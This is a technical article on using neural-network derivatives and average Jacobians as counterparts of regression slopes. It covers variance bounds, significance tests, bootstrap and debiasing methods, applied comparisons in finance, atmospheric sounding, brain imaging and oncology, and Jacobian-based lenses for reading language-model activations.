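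Dividing the spread by the square root of the sample size gives 0.026 / 20, or 0.0013. This is the error from averaging a known function over 400 random inputs. It leaves out the error in the fitted function, which is much larger here.

Some of the spread can still come from noise, because a flexible network can fit individual observations too closely. The analyst can check for this by refitting the network to new or resampled data and comparing the sensitivities at the same inputs. If the curvature is real, the sensitivities follow a similar pattern in each refit.

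### A bound on the spread

Dixon and Polson also derive an upper limit on the spread for ReLU networks, and say that it guarantees finite bootstrapped confidence intervals. Within each linear region the sensitivity is constant, so over the whole input space it takes a finite list of values a₁, a₂, and so on. Their limit is

variance of the sensitivity ≤ ½ (a₁² + a₂² + ⋯)

They point out that it holds for any number of data points. This shows that it concerns the spread, because a useful limit on sampling error would shrink with more data.

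The proof incorrectly gives the variance as the sum of aₘ² pₘ(1 − pₘ), where aₘ is the slope in region m and pₘ is the share of inputs in that region. This formula treats membership in different regions as uncorrelated, but an input in one region can't be in another. For example, if the slope is 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, as with |x|, the variance is 1, but the formula gives 0.5.

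The limit still holds, partly by luck. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the proof's formula would justify a factor of ¼ instead of ½. In this example, a factor of ¼ would give a limit of 0.5, which is too low, while ½ gives exactly 1.

Popoviciu's inequality repairs the proof, because it limits the variance of a quantity that always lies between m and M to at most (M − m)²/4. Since (M − m)² is never more than 2(M² + m²), the variance is at most ½(M² + m²). Adding the squared slopes of the other regions cannot lower this bound.

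The same inequality gives a simpler limit for one hidden layer. The sensitivity lies between the sum of the negative c_k and the sum of the positive c_k, where c_k is the product of the weights on the path through unit k. The width of that range is the sum of the absolute values, so

variance of the sensitivity ≤ ¼ (|c₁| + |c₂| + ⋯)²

This also covers tanh and doesn't require counting regions. In the earlier example f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with independent standard normal inputs, the sensitivity to x₁ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on which units are on. Its true variance is 1.25, the simpler limit is 2.25, and Dixon and Polson's limit is 7.

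Their limit gets much looser in wide networks because it adds up all the regions. With two inputs, 100 hidden units can create up to 5,051 regions. If the slope is close to 1 in all of them, the variance is close to zero, but the limit is about 2,500. The simpler limit can also be loose. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is linear, the limit is 1 although the variance is 0.

An appendix to the draft gives a formula for how often a sensitivity can exceed its average by a given factor. The formula assumes that the sensitivity's terms switch on and off independently, but hidden units often don't. Suppose 20 units have identical weights, and each adds 1 to the sensitivity when it is on, which is half the time. The sensitivity is then either 0 or 20. According to the formula, it exceeds 19 at most 4% of the time, but it actually does so 50% of the time.

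### The summaries in NeuralSens

The spread is useful as a description of the fitted curve. *NeuralSens*, a package for the statistics language R, reports three summaries for each input: the mean of the sensitivities, their standard deviation and their mean square. For the simulated rule from the earlier test, Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus noise, the printed results are:

| Input | True sensitivity | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean square |
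|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2X₁ | −0.005 | 1.945 | 3.782 |
| X₂ | −0.5 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.240 |
| X₃ | 0 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

The mean sensitivity is the counterpart of a regression slope, and the standard deviation shows whether the sensitivity varies. The mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so it is large if an input has a steady effect, a varying effect or both. It is therefore a better measure of importance than the mean, which would rank X₁ about as low as the irrelevant X₃.

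The package's guidance gives three rules for reading the table. If the mean and standard deviation are both near zero, the input is irrelevant. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is linear. If the standard deviation is clearly above zero, the relationship is nonlinear, whatever the mean.

A large standard deviation in the sensitivity to an input can come from an interaction with another input as well as from a nonlinear effect of the input itself. For Y = X₁X₂ with standard normal inputs, the sensitivity to X₁ is X₂, which has a standard deviation of 1, even though Y is linear in X₁ for any fixed X₂.

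It is also unclear how small a standard deviation counts as near zero. X₂ has a standard deviation of 0.067 here although its true effect is exactly linear, and Dixon and Polson's network with two hidden units had one of 0.109 on a linear rule. An analyst can get a benchmark by fitting a linear regression to the real data, generating new outcomes from it with the same inputs and a similar amount of noise, and training the same kind of network on those outcomes several times. The standard deviations from these networks show how much spread a linear relationship would produce.

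*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes two tests based on the derivative, one for any association between an input and the outcome and one for a nonlinear association. The tests use permutations, shuffling the data to remove the relationship in question, because the large-sample distribution of the derivative is "not easily derived".

Readers who compare importance scores across studies need to know which version of the mean square each study uses. The 2020 preprint of *NeuralSens* uses the mean square, and the 2022 journal article takes its square root. X₁ is about 16 times as important as X₂ by the first definition, and about 4 times by the second.

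None of the summaries includes a standard error. The 2022 *NeuralSens* article says that the derivatives will be the same regardless of training conditions if the network predicts precisely enough. The hundred networks trained on the Singapore travel survey are strong evidence against relying on this, because their slopes were unstable even though their predictions were stable.

### Alpha-curves

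The 2025 journal version of *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* replaces the single importance score with a curve. For each number α from 1 upwards, it computes

(average of |sensitivity|^α)^(1/α)

At α = 1 this is the average absolute sensitivity, and at α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α grows, the largest sensitivities get more weight and the value approaches the maximum. If an input's curve starts low and then climbs steeply, the input has a large sensitivity in a small part of the data.

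This addition is useful because a single score could lead an analyst to drop an input that matters for only a few cases. According to the paper, however, a rising curve doesn't show whether the cause is an interaction or a nonlinear effect of the input itself.

The paper also says that a curve is flat only when the input's effect is linear, and that the curves are at least as informative as the distribution of sensitivities. That holds only for absolute sensitivities, because the calculation drops the sign. The function |x| has a slope of −1 on one side and 1 on the other, so its α-curve is flat. (The paper assumes smooth functions, but a version of |x| with a slightly rounded corner gives almost the same curve.) The ordinary standard deviation of the sensitivities is 1, which shows the change of direction.

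The paper's main example is Y = X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1∛X₃, with 50,000 standard normal inputs and exact derivatives in place of a network. The mean square ranks X₃ far below the other two inputs, but the α-curve for X₃ rises steeply because the slope of a cube root is infinite at zero. Changes in X₃ near zero have little effect on Y because the steep part of the cube root is extremely short, although the paper concludes that they cause large changes. Raising X₃ from −0.01 to 0.01 adds 0.04 to Y, and raising it from −2 to 2 adds 0.25, compared with 8 for X₂.

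The high end of the curve can also be unstable. In this example, the maximum sensitivity depends on how close the nearest observation is to zero. The maximum is typically around 40 with 50,000 observations, and would be around 20 times as large with a hundred times as many. The mean squared sensitivity is infinite in the population, so its sample value tends to keep growing with the sample size. In a trained network, the maximum could just as easily come from a wiggle in the fitted function where there is little data.

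### Horel and Giesecke's significance test

A t-test in a linear regression asks whether a slope could be zero. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, developed a counterpart for networks. Their statistic for input j is the average squared sensitivity:

λⱼ = E[(∂g/∂xⱼ)²]

Here g is the true regression function, and the analyst estimates λⱼ by averaging the network's squared sensitivities over the data. The test also allows other weightings of the inputs. In a linear model, λⱼ is the squared slope. The null hypothesis is λⱼ = 0, which means the sensitivity is zero everywhere, because squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

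An estimated λⱼ is never negative, so even an irrelevant input gets a positive value, and the analyst needs to know how large that value could be by chance. Linear regression has a simple cut-off. With 400 observations, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a standardised input that is unrelated to the others, a squared slope above about 0.0096 is significant at the 5% level. The cut-off comes from the chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable.

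Horel and Giesecke let the number of a network's hidden units grow slowly with the sample size. They prove that the network's error, suitably scaled up, then behaves like a random smooth function. Under the null hypothesis, the scaled statistic behaves like the average squared slope of that function. They call the resulting distribution a mixture of chi-squares. More exactly, it is a constant B² times the ratio of two weighted sums of the same chi-square variables.

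The constant B, which the analyst doesn't know, limits how large the true function and its derivatives can be. If B is too small, the test finds too many inputs significant, and if B is too large, it misses real effects. Horel and Giesecke add columns of random noise to the inputs and estimate B from the largest statistic among these columns.

The noise variance does not appear in the limiting distribution, whereas in a regression, doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles every standard error. The variance cancels because the random function is the point at which a random process reaches its maximum, and multiplying the process by a constant doesn't move that point. In practice, analysts therefore rely heavily on random columns, as Richman and Wüthrich did in their check on the French insurance data.

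The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and a bounded, S-shaped activation function. The proof needs a limit on how many substantially different functions a network can represent, and the known limits for deeper networks are too loose. The statistic itself can still be computed for other networks. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) uses its square root to rank the inputs of a ReLU network with two hidden layers, but without a significance test.

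### How well the test works

Horel and Giesecke simulated 100,000 observations with eight independent inputs, uniform from −1 to 1, and very little noise:

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

X₈ has no effect. The table compares the network's statistics with the true values, obtained by differentiating the rule. The last three columns give the share of 250 simulated datasets in which the input was significant at the 5% level under each test. The series method computes the limiting distribution from the chi-square formula, and the discretised method approximates it with 500 random networks.

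| Input | True λ | Network's λ | Series | Discretised | t-test in a linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.333 | 1.31 | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| X₂ | 0.333 | 0.332 | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| X₄ | 0.273 | 0.267 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| X₅ | 0.487 | 0.480 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| X₇ | 0.010 | 0.0101 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X₈ | 0 | 0.000004 | 35% | 0% | 4% |

The statistics are within about 2% of the truth, but the significance levels are much less accurate. A correct test at the 5% level should find X₈ significant in about 12 of the 250 datasets. The series method did so in about 87, and the discretised method in none. The discretised method's rate of 0% means that its cut-off is too high, although Horel and Giesecke describe the result as perfect. The high cut-off hid no real effects here because even the weakest had a statistic over 2,000 times that of X₈, but it could easily hide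 some with a few hundred noisy observations.

They also ran the test with correlated inputs, where they found X₈ significant in 0.4% of datasets and still detected every real effect. The strongest correlation was about 0.5, which raises an OLS standard error by only about 15%, so this is little evidence of how the test performs with near-duplicate inputs.

The t-test missed most of the inputs because their average slopes are zero, so its results were almost correct as a test for linear trends. A regression that included squares and products of the inputs would have found most of these effects, so the simulation is better evidence against a purely linear regression than against regression in general.

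Horel and Giesecke then applied the discretised test to 76,247 home sales in Merced County, California, with the logarithm of the price as the outcome. Of the 68 inputs, 64 were significant. The last sale price had the largest statistic, 1.640, followed by land area with 1.615 and the month of sale with 1.340. The floor area of the home ranked tenth with 0.057.

With so many sales, even small effects can be significant, so the ranking is more informative than the test. In a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised variables, the statistics would add up to the share of variance explained, which can't exceed 1, but here the first three alone add up to 4.6. If the outcome was standardised too, the network must have steep curves, strong interactions or large slopes that offset one another on correlated inputs. Horel and Giesecke attribute the month's high rank to seasonal prices. Seasonality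 may be part of the reason, but months are whole numbers, so the data don't determine the network's slope between them.

Dixon and Polson object that the test is limited to one hidden layer and that its large-sample approximation may be poor for networks with few hidden units. The 35% result supports the objection about the approximation. They also warn that the statistic could be infinite if the gradient is unbounded. This happens with the cube root, but Horel and Giesecke's assumptions rule out such functions. Dixon and Polson offer a limit on the spread as the alternative, but it gives no way to test whether an input matters.

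*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) avoids the large-sample formula by treating the network's weights as uncertain and measuring how strongly the data count against a zero effect. It also applies the same measure to part of the input range or to a single observation. This is useful when an input matters only above some threshold, because a single result for the whole range would be misleading.

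### Retraining on resampled data

The bootstrap gives an interval for the average sensitivity, which a significance test does not. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original observations, with replacement, retrains the network and recalculates the average. After a few hundred repetitions, the standard deviation of the averages estimates the standard error.

Dixon and Polson suggest bootstrap sampling for confidence intervals of the sensitivity distribution. The analyst must retrain the network on each bootstrap sample. Resampling only the sensitivities of one fitted network again gives the spread divided by the square root of the sample size, which is zero for a linear network. Horel and Giesecke avoided the bootstrap because retraining takes a lot of computation.

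Each retrained network also has new starting weights, so the bootstrap standard error includes the randomness of training. This is right if the analyst reports one network, but an analyst who reports the average of ten should retrain ten for every resampled dataset, or 2,000 networks for 200 repetitions. Resampling also duplicates observations, and if copies of the same observation land in both the training and validation data, early stopping may end training too late.

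The bootstrap's main weakness is that its intervals don't account for an error that every network shares. Suppose a weight penalty shrinks a true slope of 1 to 0.9 on average. With 400 observations, the standard error is about 0.045, and a 95% interval contains the true slope only about 40% of the time. With 1,600 observations and the same penalty, the interval is half as wide and contains the true slope less than 1% of the time.

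### Correcting the average

Debiased estimation uses the network's prediction errors to correct its average sensitivity. For one input with density p(x), define

q(x) = −p′(x) / p(x)

For a normal input, q(x) is the distance from the mean divided by the variance. Integration by parts, the step that proves Stein's lemma, gives E[h′(X)] = E[q(X)h(X)] for any smooth function h if the density falls to zero at the edges. Now let h be g − f, the gap between the true function g and the network f. The left side becomes the error in the network's average sensitivity. On the right side, the analyst can replace the unknown g(X) with the outcome Y, because the noise averages to zero. The corrected estimate is therefore

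average of f′(xᵢ) + average of q(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

In the penalty example, f(x) is 0.9x and the true slope is 1. The prediction errors rise by 0.1 per unit of x, so the correction adds 0.1. The correction should use observations that the network did not train on, because an overfitted network has almost no errors on its training data. The usual solution is to split the data into parts, train on all but one, calculate the correction on the part left out, and repeat this for each part.

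The standard error is the standard deviation of f′(xᵢ) + q(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) across observations, divided by the square root of the sample size. Here the spread does contribute to the uncertainty of the average, together with a term for the noise. The table gives the large-sample formulas' results for 400 observations, a standard normal input, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an accurate network:

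| | Y = X + noise | Y = X² + noise |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the sensitivity | 0 | 2 |
| Spread divided by √400 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Ordinary OLS standard error | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| Robust OLS standard error | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Standard error of the debiased average | 0.050 | 0.112 |

For the straight line, the debiased average is exactly as uncertain as the OLS slope. For X², both have a true value of zero, but the debiased average is more precise because the network fits the curve, which OLS leaves in the errors. The ordinary OLS standard error for X² is about half what it should be because it assumes errors of similar size everywhere. A straight line fitted to a parabola has its largest errors at the extremes, where they affect the slope most. Schäper recommends robust standard errors, which allow the size of the errors to vary, when regression estimates an average derivative.

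With several inputs, the correction for one input uses the slope of the joint density in that input's direction. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the correction gives a standard error of 0.35, the same as OLS. This large uncertainty can't be seen from the Jacobian alone.

The analyst usually has to estimate q as well. In R-OLS, the residualised input plays the role of q. Schäper suggests bootstrapping the simple version of R-OLS, but notes that its estimate may approach the right answer slowly as the data grow, which makes inference difficult. The doubly residualised version addresses this problem.

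Debiasing fails if the density does not fall to zero at the edges. For an input that is uniform from −1 to 1, p′(x) is zero everywhere inside the range, so q and the correction are also zero, however wrong the network is. The OLS-weighted average of slopes is a safer target for such data because it gives slopes near the ends almost no weight.

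## What do sensitivities show beside a linear model on real data?

When the true slopes are unknown, an analyst can still compare a network's sensitivities with a linear model's coefficients. If the relationship is curved, even a perfect network can have average slopes that differ from the OLS coefficients, so a difference doesn't show which model is wrong. The models can also agree on wrong slopes, because both learn from the same data and can share its errors. Researchers have made such comparisons for stock returns, water vapour, brain activity and cancer treatment, but the amount of outside evidence about which slopes to believe varies widely across these applications.

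### Thirty years of stock returns

The August 2020 version of Dixon and Polson's paper covers 3,290 stocks from the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, with monthly data from 1989 to 2018. The 49 inputs, called factors, are 19 company characteristics, such as trading activity and the ratio of earnings to price, and yes-or-no columns for sectors. Each month, Dixon and Polson fitted new models to about 1,000 stocks and used them to predict the next month's returns.

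They fitted OLS, a network and a LASSO, which is a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Their LASSO also included squares of the factors and products of pairs of factors. They plot slopes only for the network and the LASSO, so the plot doesn't show whether the network's slopes match those of OLS.

Trading activity, market capitalisation (the total value of a company's shares) and total assets were the most important factors that the LASSO and the neural network had in common. The network's top three were earnings to price, forecast earnings to price, and sales relative to the value of the whole business. Interactions were prominent in the LASSO but not in the network.

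The network's slopes for its leading factors also varied much more than the LASSO's over the ten years shown. Dixon and Polson suggest that this variation may be why the network predicts extreme returns better. But the variation may also be noise, because a tanh network with two hidden layers of 50 units has about 5,100 parameters, and they refitted it every month to only about 1,000 stocks.

The comparison may also make the LASSO look steadier than it is. Because the LASSO model includes squares and products of the factors, a factor's coefficient is only part of its slope, whereas the network's derivative is the whole slope.

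In all but two months, OLS predicted new data almost as well as the network, so the prediction errors give little reason to prefer either set of slopes. The network's mean squared error was 0.026, compared with 0.254 for OLS, but the OLS error falls to 0.028 without January 2000 and October 2015. If every month counts equally, the OLS error in those two months was about 39, which means that a typical prediction missed by more than 600 percentage points. The regression must have failed in those months, perhaps because some of the sector columns were nearly collinear.

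The financial results don't settle the question either. Portfolios of the stocks with the highest predicted returns had an information ratio about 1.5 times as high when the predictions came from the network as when they came from OLS. But that network used ReLU and had 100 units per layer, while the sensitivities came from a tanh network with 50. The LASSO had a smaller error than OLS but a slightly lower information ratio, so a model that predicts returns more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better portfolio.

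### A smaller model for the same stocks

Dixon and colleagues' 2022 follow-up covered 30 years instead of the most recent 10 and used a smoothed ReLU. In that study, a full network had a lower information ratio than the LASSO. The network's financial advantage over a linear model therefore seems to depend on the period or the design.

The follow-up compares the slopes of the full network with those of a smaller model, which compresses the factors by partial least squares before passing them to a network. Dixon and colleagues calculated the slopes for a stock with average values of every factor, then averaged them over all the months:

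| Factor | Full network | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation, trading activity, earnings volatility | Strongly positive | Strongly positive |
| Total assets, book-to-price ratio, cash flow volatility | Strongly negative | Strongly negative |
| Cash flow to price | Near zero | Near zero |
| Operating earnings relative to business value | Strongly positive | Weakly positive |
| Growth in total assets | Weakly negative | Strongly negative |

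The full network's slopes were up to about 50% larger than the compressed model's, and its largest interactions were about ten times larger. The leading interactions also differed. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the full network is too sensitive because it has too many parameters. Its low R² on new data and the large gap between its results on training data and new data support this conclusion. However, compression can also shrink correct slopes, so the compressed model's values aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

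Averaging over 30 years hides variation between months. Dixon and colleagues say that expected returns are, on average, largely independent of cash flow to price, but its slope was among the most variable from month to month in both models. A factor that raises returns in half the months and lowers them by about as much in the other half would also have an average slope near zero. The strength of interactions also varied. Between October 2007 and October 2009, the smaller model's interactions were strongest in October 2008, just after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

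The shared signs are also less informative than they look. Market capitalisation and total assets both measure a company's size, so they are correlated and their separate slopes are hard to estimate. Both enter as logarithms, so the difference between them is the log of market value per dollar of assets. A positive slope for market capitalisation and a negative slope for total assets therefore suggest that companies with a high market value relative to their assets had higher returns, as does the negative slope for the book-to-price ratio.

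Finance researchers have long reported the opposite pattern, the value premium, in older American data. Their finding doesn't directly contradict these slopes, because the slopes hold earnings and many other factors fixed. But the best-known outside evidence doesn't clearly support the signs the two models agree on.

### Water vapour seen from a satellite

Physics gives clearer expectations in atmospheric sounding, where a satellite measures microwaves from the atmosphere and software uses them to estimate the temperature or moisture at each height. *Neural network Jacobian analysis for high-resolution profiling of the atmosphere* (Blackwell, 2012) compares a network with a linear regression for a proposed instrument with 80 channels, each measuring a narrow band of frequencies. The 7,547 atmospheric profiles came from weather balloons and rockets around the world, but a physical model simulated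 the instrument's measurements for each profile.

Both models estimated water vapour at 50 heights, and the network was more accurate throughout the atmosphere. Each model has 4,000 slopes, one for each pair of channel and height. Blackwell standardised the inputs and outputs and calculated the network's slopes at the average measurements.

In the more opaque channels, the air absorbs more of the radiation from lower levels before it can reach the satellite, so these channels mostly carry information about high altitudes. They generally had more influence on the network's estimates for greater heights. The regression's slopes had the same broad features.

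The two sets of slopes differed in their details, with the regression's changing smoothly from one channel and height to the next while the network's were jagged. Blackwell suggests the network may be using nonlinear or non-Gaussian relationships in the data. Another explanation is that neighbouring channels receive radiation from overlapping layers of air, so their measurements are strongly correlated and their separate slopes are unreliable. Comparing several training runs would show how much of the jaggedness is training noise.

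Blackwell also calculated the network's slopes for a dry, an average and a moist atmosphere, whose water vapour would form layers about 1, 8 and 25 millimetres deep if it all condensed. A linear regression has the same slopes in all three cases, but the network's slopes generally grew with the amount of water, and some changed sign. At middle heights in the dry atmosphere, the slopes were negative for channels 75 to 79 and positive for channels 70 to 74. In the moist atmosphere, this pattern reversed, with clearly negative slopes for channels 70 to 74.

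Physics predicts a shift in this direction. More water vapour at a given height makes the air there more opaque, so the radiation that reaches the satellite comes from higher, colder air and the measurement falls. The channel that best observes a height should therefore usually have a negative slope for moisture at that height. In moister air every channel observes a higher layer, so observing the same middle heights takes more transparent channels, which are the lower-numbered water vapour channels. This agreement with physics is the best reason in any of the four comparisons to believe a network's varying slopes over a linear model's fixed ones.

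A more complete test would multiply the network's Jacobian by that of the physical model, which gives the derivative of each channel's measurement with respect to the water vapour at each height. The product, called the averaging kernel, shows how the estimated profile responds to a change in the true profile. Ideally, extra vapour at 5 km would raise the estimate at 5 km by the same amount and leave the estimates at other heights unchanged. Blackwell defines the averaging kernel but plots only the Jacobians of the network and the regression. Plotting the kernel for both models would show whether the network's jagged slopes combine into sensible estimates.

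### How nonlinear is a brain region?

A linear model can also serve as a baseline with zero variation, because its Jacobian is the same for every input. In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network's Jacobian varies between inputs and used the result to compare brain regions.

The data come from four people who looked at thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. The scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers fitted two models to 8,000 photographs per person. For each photograph, the inputs were 768 numbers from CLIP, an existing image-recognition network, and the outputs were the voxels' responses. Both models had four layers, but only one had ReLU between its layers, so the other was linear.

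They then calculated the Jacobian for each of 1,000 test photographs. Their measure for one voxel takes three steps:

1. Average the voxel's 768 slopes over all the photographs.
2. For each photograph, add up the absolute differences between its slopes and those averages, which gives one distance per photograph.
3. Take the standard deviation of these distances.

A linear model scores zero because all the distances are zero. In the first participant, the average score was lowest in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual information. It was higher in the intermediate areas V2 to V4, and highest in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The other three showed broadly the same order, except that in one the intermediate areas did not score markedly higher than V1, and in another one of the face areas scored below V1 to V4.

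A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is linear, because the last step measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. For example, if inputs are spread evenly around zero, the function |x| has slopes of −1 and 1. Their average is 0, so every distance is 1 and the standard deviation is zero, even though the function has a sharp corner. A single ReLU unit that is on for exactly half the inputs also scores zero. The average distance, which Gao and colleagues calculate as an intermediate step, would be a safer measure.

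This flaw also affects one of their checks. They tested a single ReLU unit on 1,001 evenly spaced inputs at a time and reported a peak at the corner. With the sampling they describe, the score there would be only about 0.0005, but it looks like a clear peak because they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. The measure worked better in larger random networks, where the distances vary more. It rose from 0 without activation functions to about 0.16 with two layers of them.

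The measure also grows if a voxel's predicted responses are larger. To check whether this mattered, Gao and colleagues standardised the slopes before measuring their variation. The resulting map for the first person correlated at 0.95 with the original, so differences in scale probably explain little of the pattern.

Overfitting is a bigger concern, because the linear and nonlinear models predicted the responses to new photographs almost equally well. If varying slopes don't improve these predictions, some of the variation may be noise that the network has fitted. Gao and colleagues instead conclude from the similar accuracy that comparing accuracy is a poor way to detect nonlinearity, and argue that their measure detects what accuracy misses. They did find slight differences in accuracy in higher brain areas, which weakly supports real nonlinearity there. A stronger check would be to apply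 the linear benchmark suggested earlier, by retraining the ReLU network on noisy responses simulated from the fitted linear model. If the higher areas still scored above V1, the order of the regions would not be evidence about the brain.

For outside support, Gao and colleagues cite the established view that visual processing becomes more complex from V1 onwards. They also found more unusual Jacobians in face and body areas for photographs of people and faces, and in scene areas for outdoor scenes, which fits the known roles of those areas. However, their models take CLIP's numbers as inputs, and these are already a highly nonlinear function of the photograph. A low score in V1 therefore means that the fitted link from CLIP to V1 is close to linear, not that V1 responds linearly to light. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that blood flow adds its own nonlinearity.

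### Predicting who responds to cancer treatment

*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) compares model sensitivities with the coefficients of a logistic regression, but its sensitivities are not derivatives. The models predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy from six features, including age, cancer type, the number of mutations in the tumour and blood albumin level. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers of 19 units on data from 964 patients.

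They then converted each model into a tensor train, which represents a function of many inputs as a product of small matrices, one for each input. They did this mainly to hide information about the patients in the training data. To build the tensor train, they ran the original model on a small sample of patients and rounded its outputs to six levels. A tensor train also makes it easy to average over some features while keeping others.

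A feature's sensitivity here is the change in the predicted score when that feature rises by one unit, averaged over all the other features. Unlike a logistic coefficient, it measures the change over a whole step rather than the rate at a point, and it is on the scale of the score rather than the log-odds.

Even for a perfect logistic model, the sensitivities and coefficients may have different proportions. Suppose two independent, standard normal inputs have coefficients of 2 and 1. Raising one input from 0 to 1, while averaging over the other, increases the average probability by 0.34 for the first input and 0.15 for the second. Dividing each pair by its larger value gives sensitivities of 1 and 0.44 and coefficients of 1 and 0.5.

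Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also divided each model's values by the largest one. The sensitivities of the converted logistic regression then matched the original coefficients almost perfectly. This is a good check on the conversion, but it isn't independent evidence about the features, because the tensor train imitates the same regression. Because of the rescaling, it also checks only the slopes' signs and relative sizes, not their absolute sizes.

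The network is a more informative comparison because the researchers trained it separately. Its converted version gave a similar pattern across the features, but with larger differences in scale. Their results on other groups of patients give some outside evidence about which model to trust. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who responded than to one who didn't:

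| Patients | Logistic regression | Network | Converted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group (964) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Held-out part of the same dataset (515) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 15 tumour types (453) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Brain tumours and tumours of unknown origin (104) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Lung cancer (198) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Rare tumours (35) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

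The network did better than logistic regression on the training patients but not on new patients overall, so these results are no reason to prefer its slopes where they differ from the logistic coefficients. The conversion also lowered the network's training AUC from 0.78 to 0.73, so the converted network's sensitivities may not describe the original network accurately.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also calculated sensitivities for separate cancer types. They found small differences between types and say that these differences can reveal effects that linear models don't capture. But they calculated these sensitivities from the converted logistic regression, and a logistic regression without interaction terms has the same slopes on the log-odds scale for every cancer type, so the differences must come from the change of scale or from errors in the conversion.

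Pancreatic cancer is the clearest case, with all its sensitivities close to zero. None of the pancreatic patients in the training group responded, and the model gave them all very low probabilities of response. A logistic model's probability barely changes with its inputs when it is close to 0, so the sensitivities would be small even if the features mattered for pancreatic cancer. Finding out which features matter for these patients would require data that include some who responded.

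## How do average Jacobians compare with linear regression inside language models?

In the comparisons so far, the network modeled something else, such as stock returns or a brain region, so its derivatives could be wrong about that thing. Inside a language model, the network itself is the object of study, and its derivatives are exact apart from rounding error. A gap between its average Jacobian and a regression therefore can't be due to a poorly fitted network.

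Researchers use both methods to translate a model's intermediate vectors into words. In 2026, average Jacobians did better than a fitted linear map at revealing concepts that a model computes on the way to its answer but doesn't output. The reason is less clear.

### Three ways to read a vector

A language model keeps one vector for each token in its input. Each layer adds an update to every vector, based on that vector and those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model normalises each vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

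The logit lens applies these last two steps to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model but badly earlier because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding.

The tuned lens corrects for this by multiplying the intermediate vector by a matrix and adding a constant vector before the final steps. Researchers fit the matrix and the constant vector separately for each layer, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's own.

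Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at the AI company Anthropic in July 2026. It also uses one matrix per layer, but the matrix is an average derivative:

J = average of ∂y(t′)/∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the intermediate vector at position t, and y(t′) is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read a vector h, the lens multiplies it by J, then applies the normalisation and the unembedding.

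| Lens | Matrix | Constant | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | None | Nothing to estimate |
| Tuned | Fitted | Fitted | Training to match the next-token probabilities |
| Jacobian | J | None | Averaging derivatives |

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses the difference in the last column, that J comes from the model's own local linear approximation rather than from fitting a decoder.

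Reverse mode needs one backward pass for each entry of the final vector, so a single prompt can take thousands of passes. But in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the J-lens beat the other two with only 10 prompts, and using more brought modest gains. In practice, they differentiate the output of the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The overall size of J doesn't matter because the normalisation removes it, so the lens only needs the right direction, as with the single-index models earlier. But the lens multiplies a derivative by the whole input and adds no intercept, so Jh is not an estimate of the final vector.

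### What each lens finds

*J-Space* (2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the spider before it can give the number of legs. With the logit lens, the lower layers give continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. "Legs" and "claws" then replace it at the top.

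Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One prompt requires the model to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" sometimes appears in the tuned lens's list, but words that predict the output rank above it.

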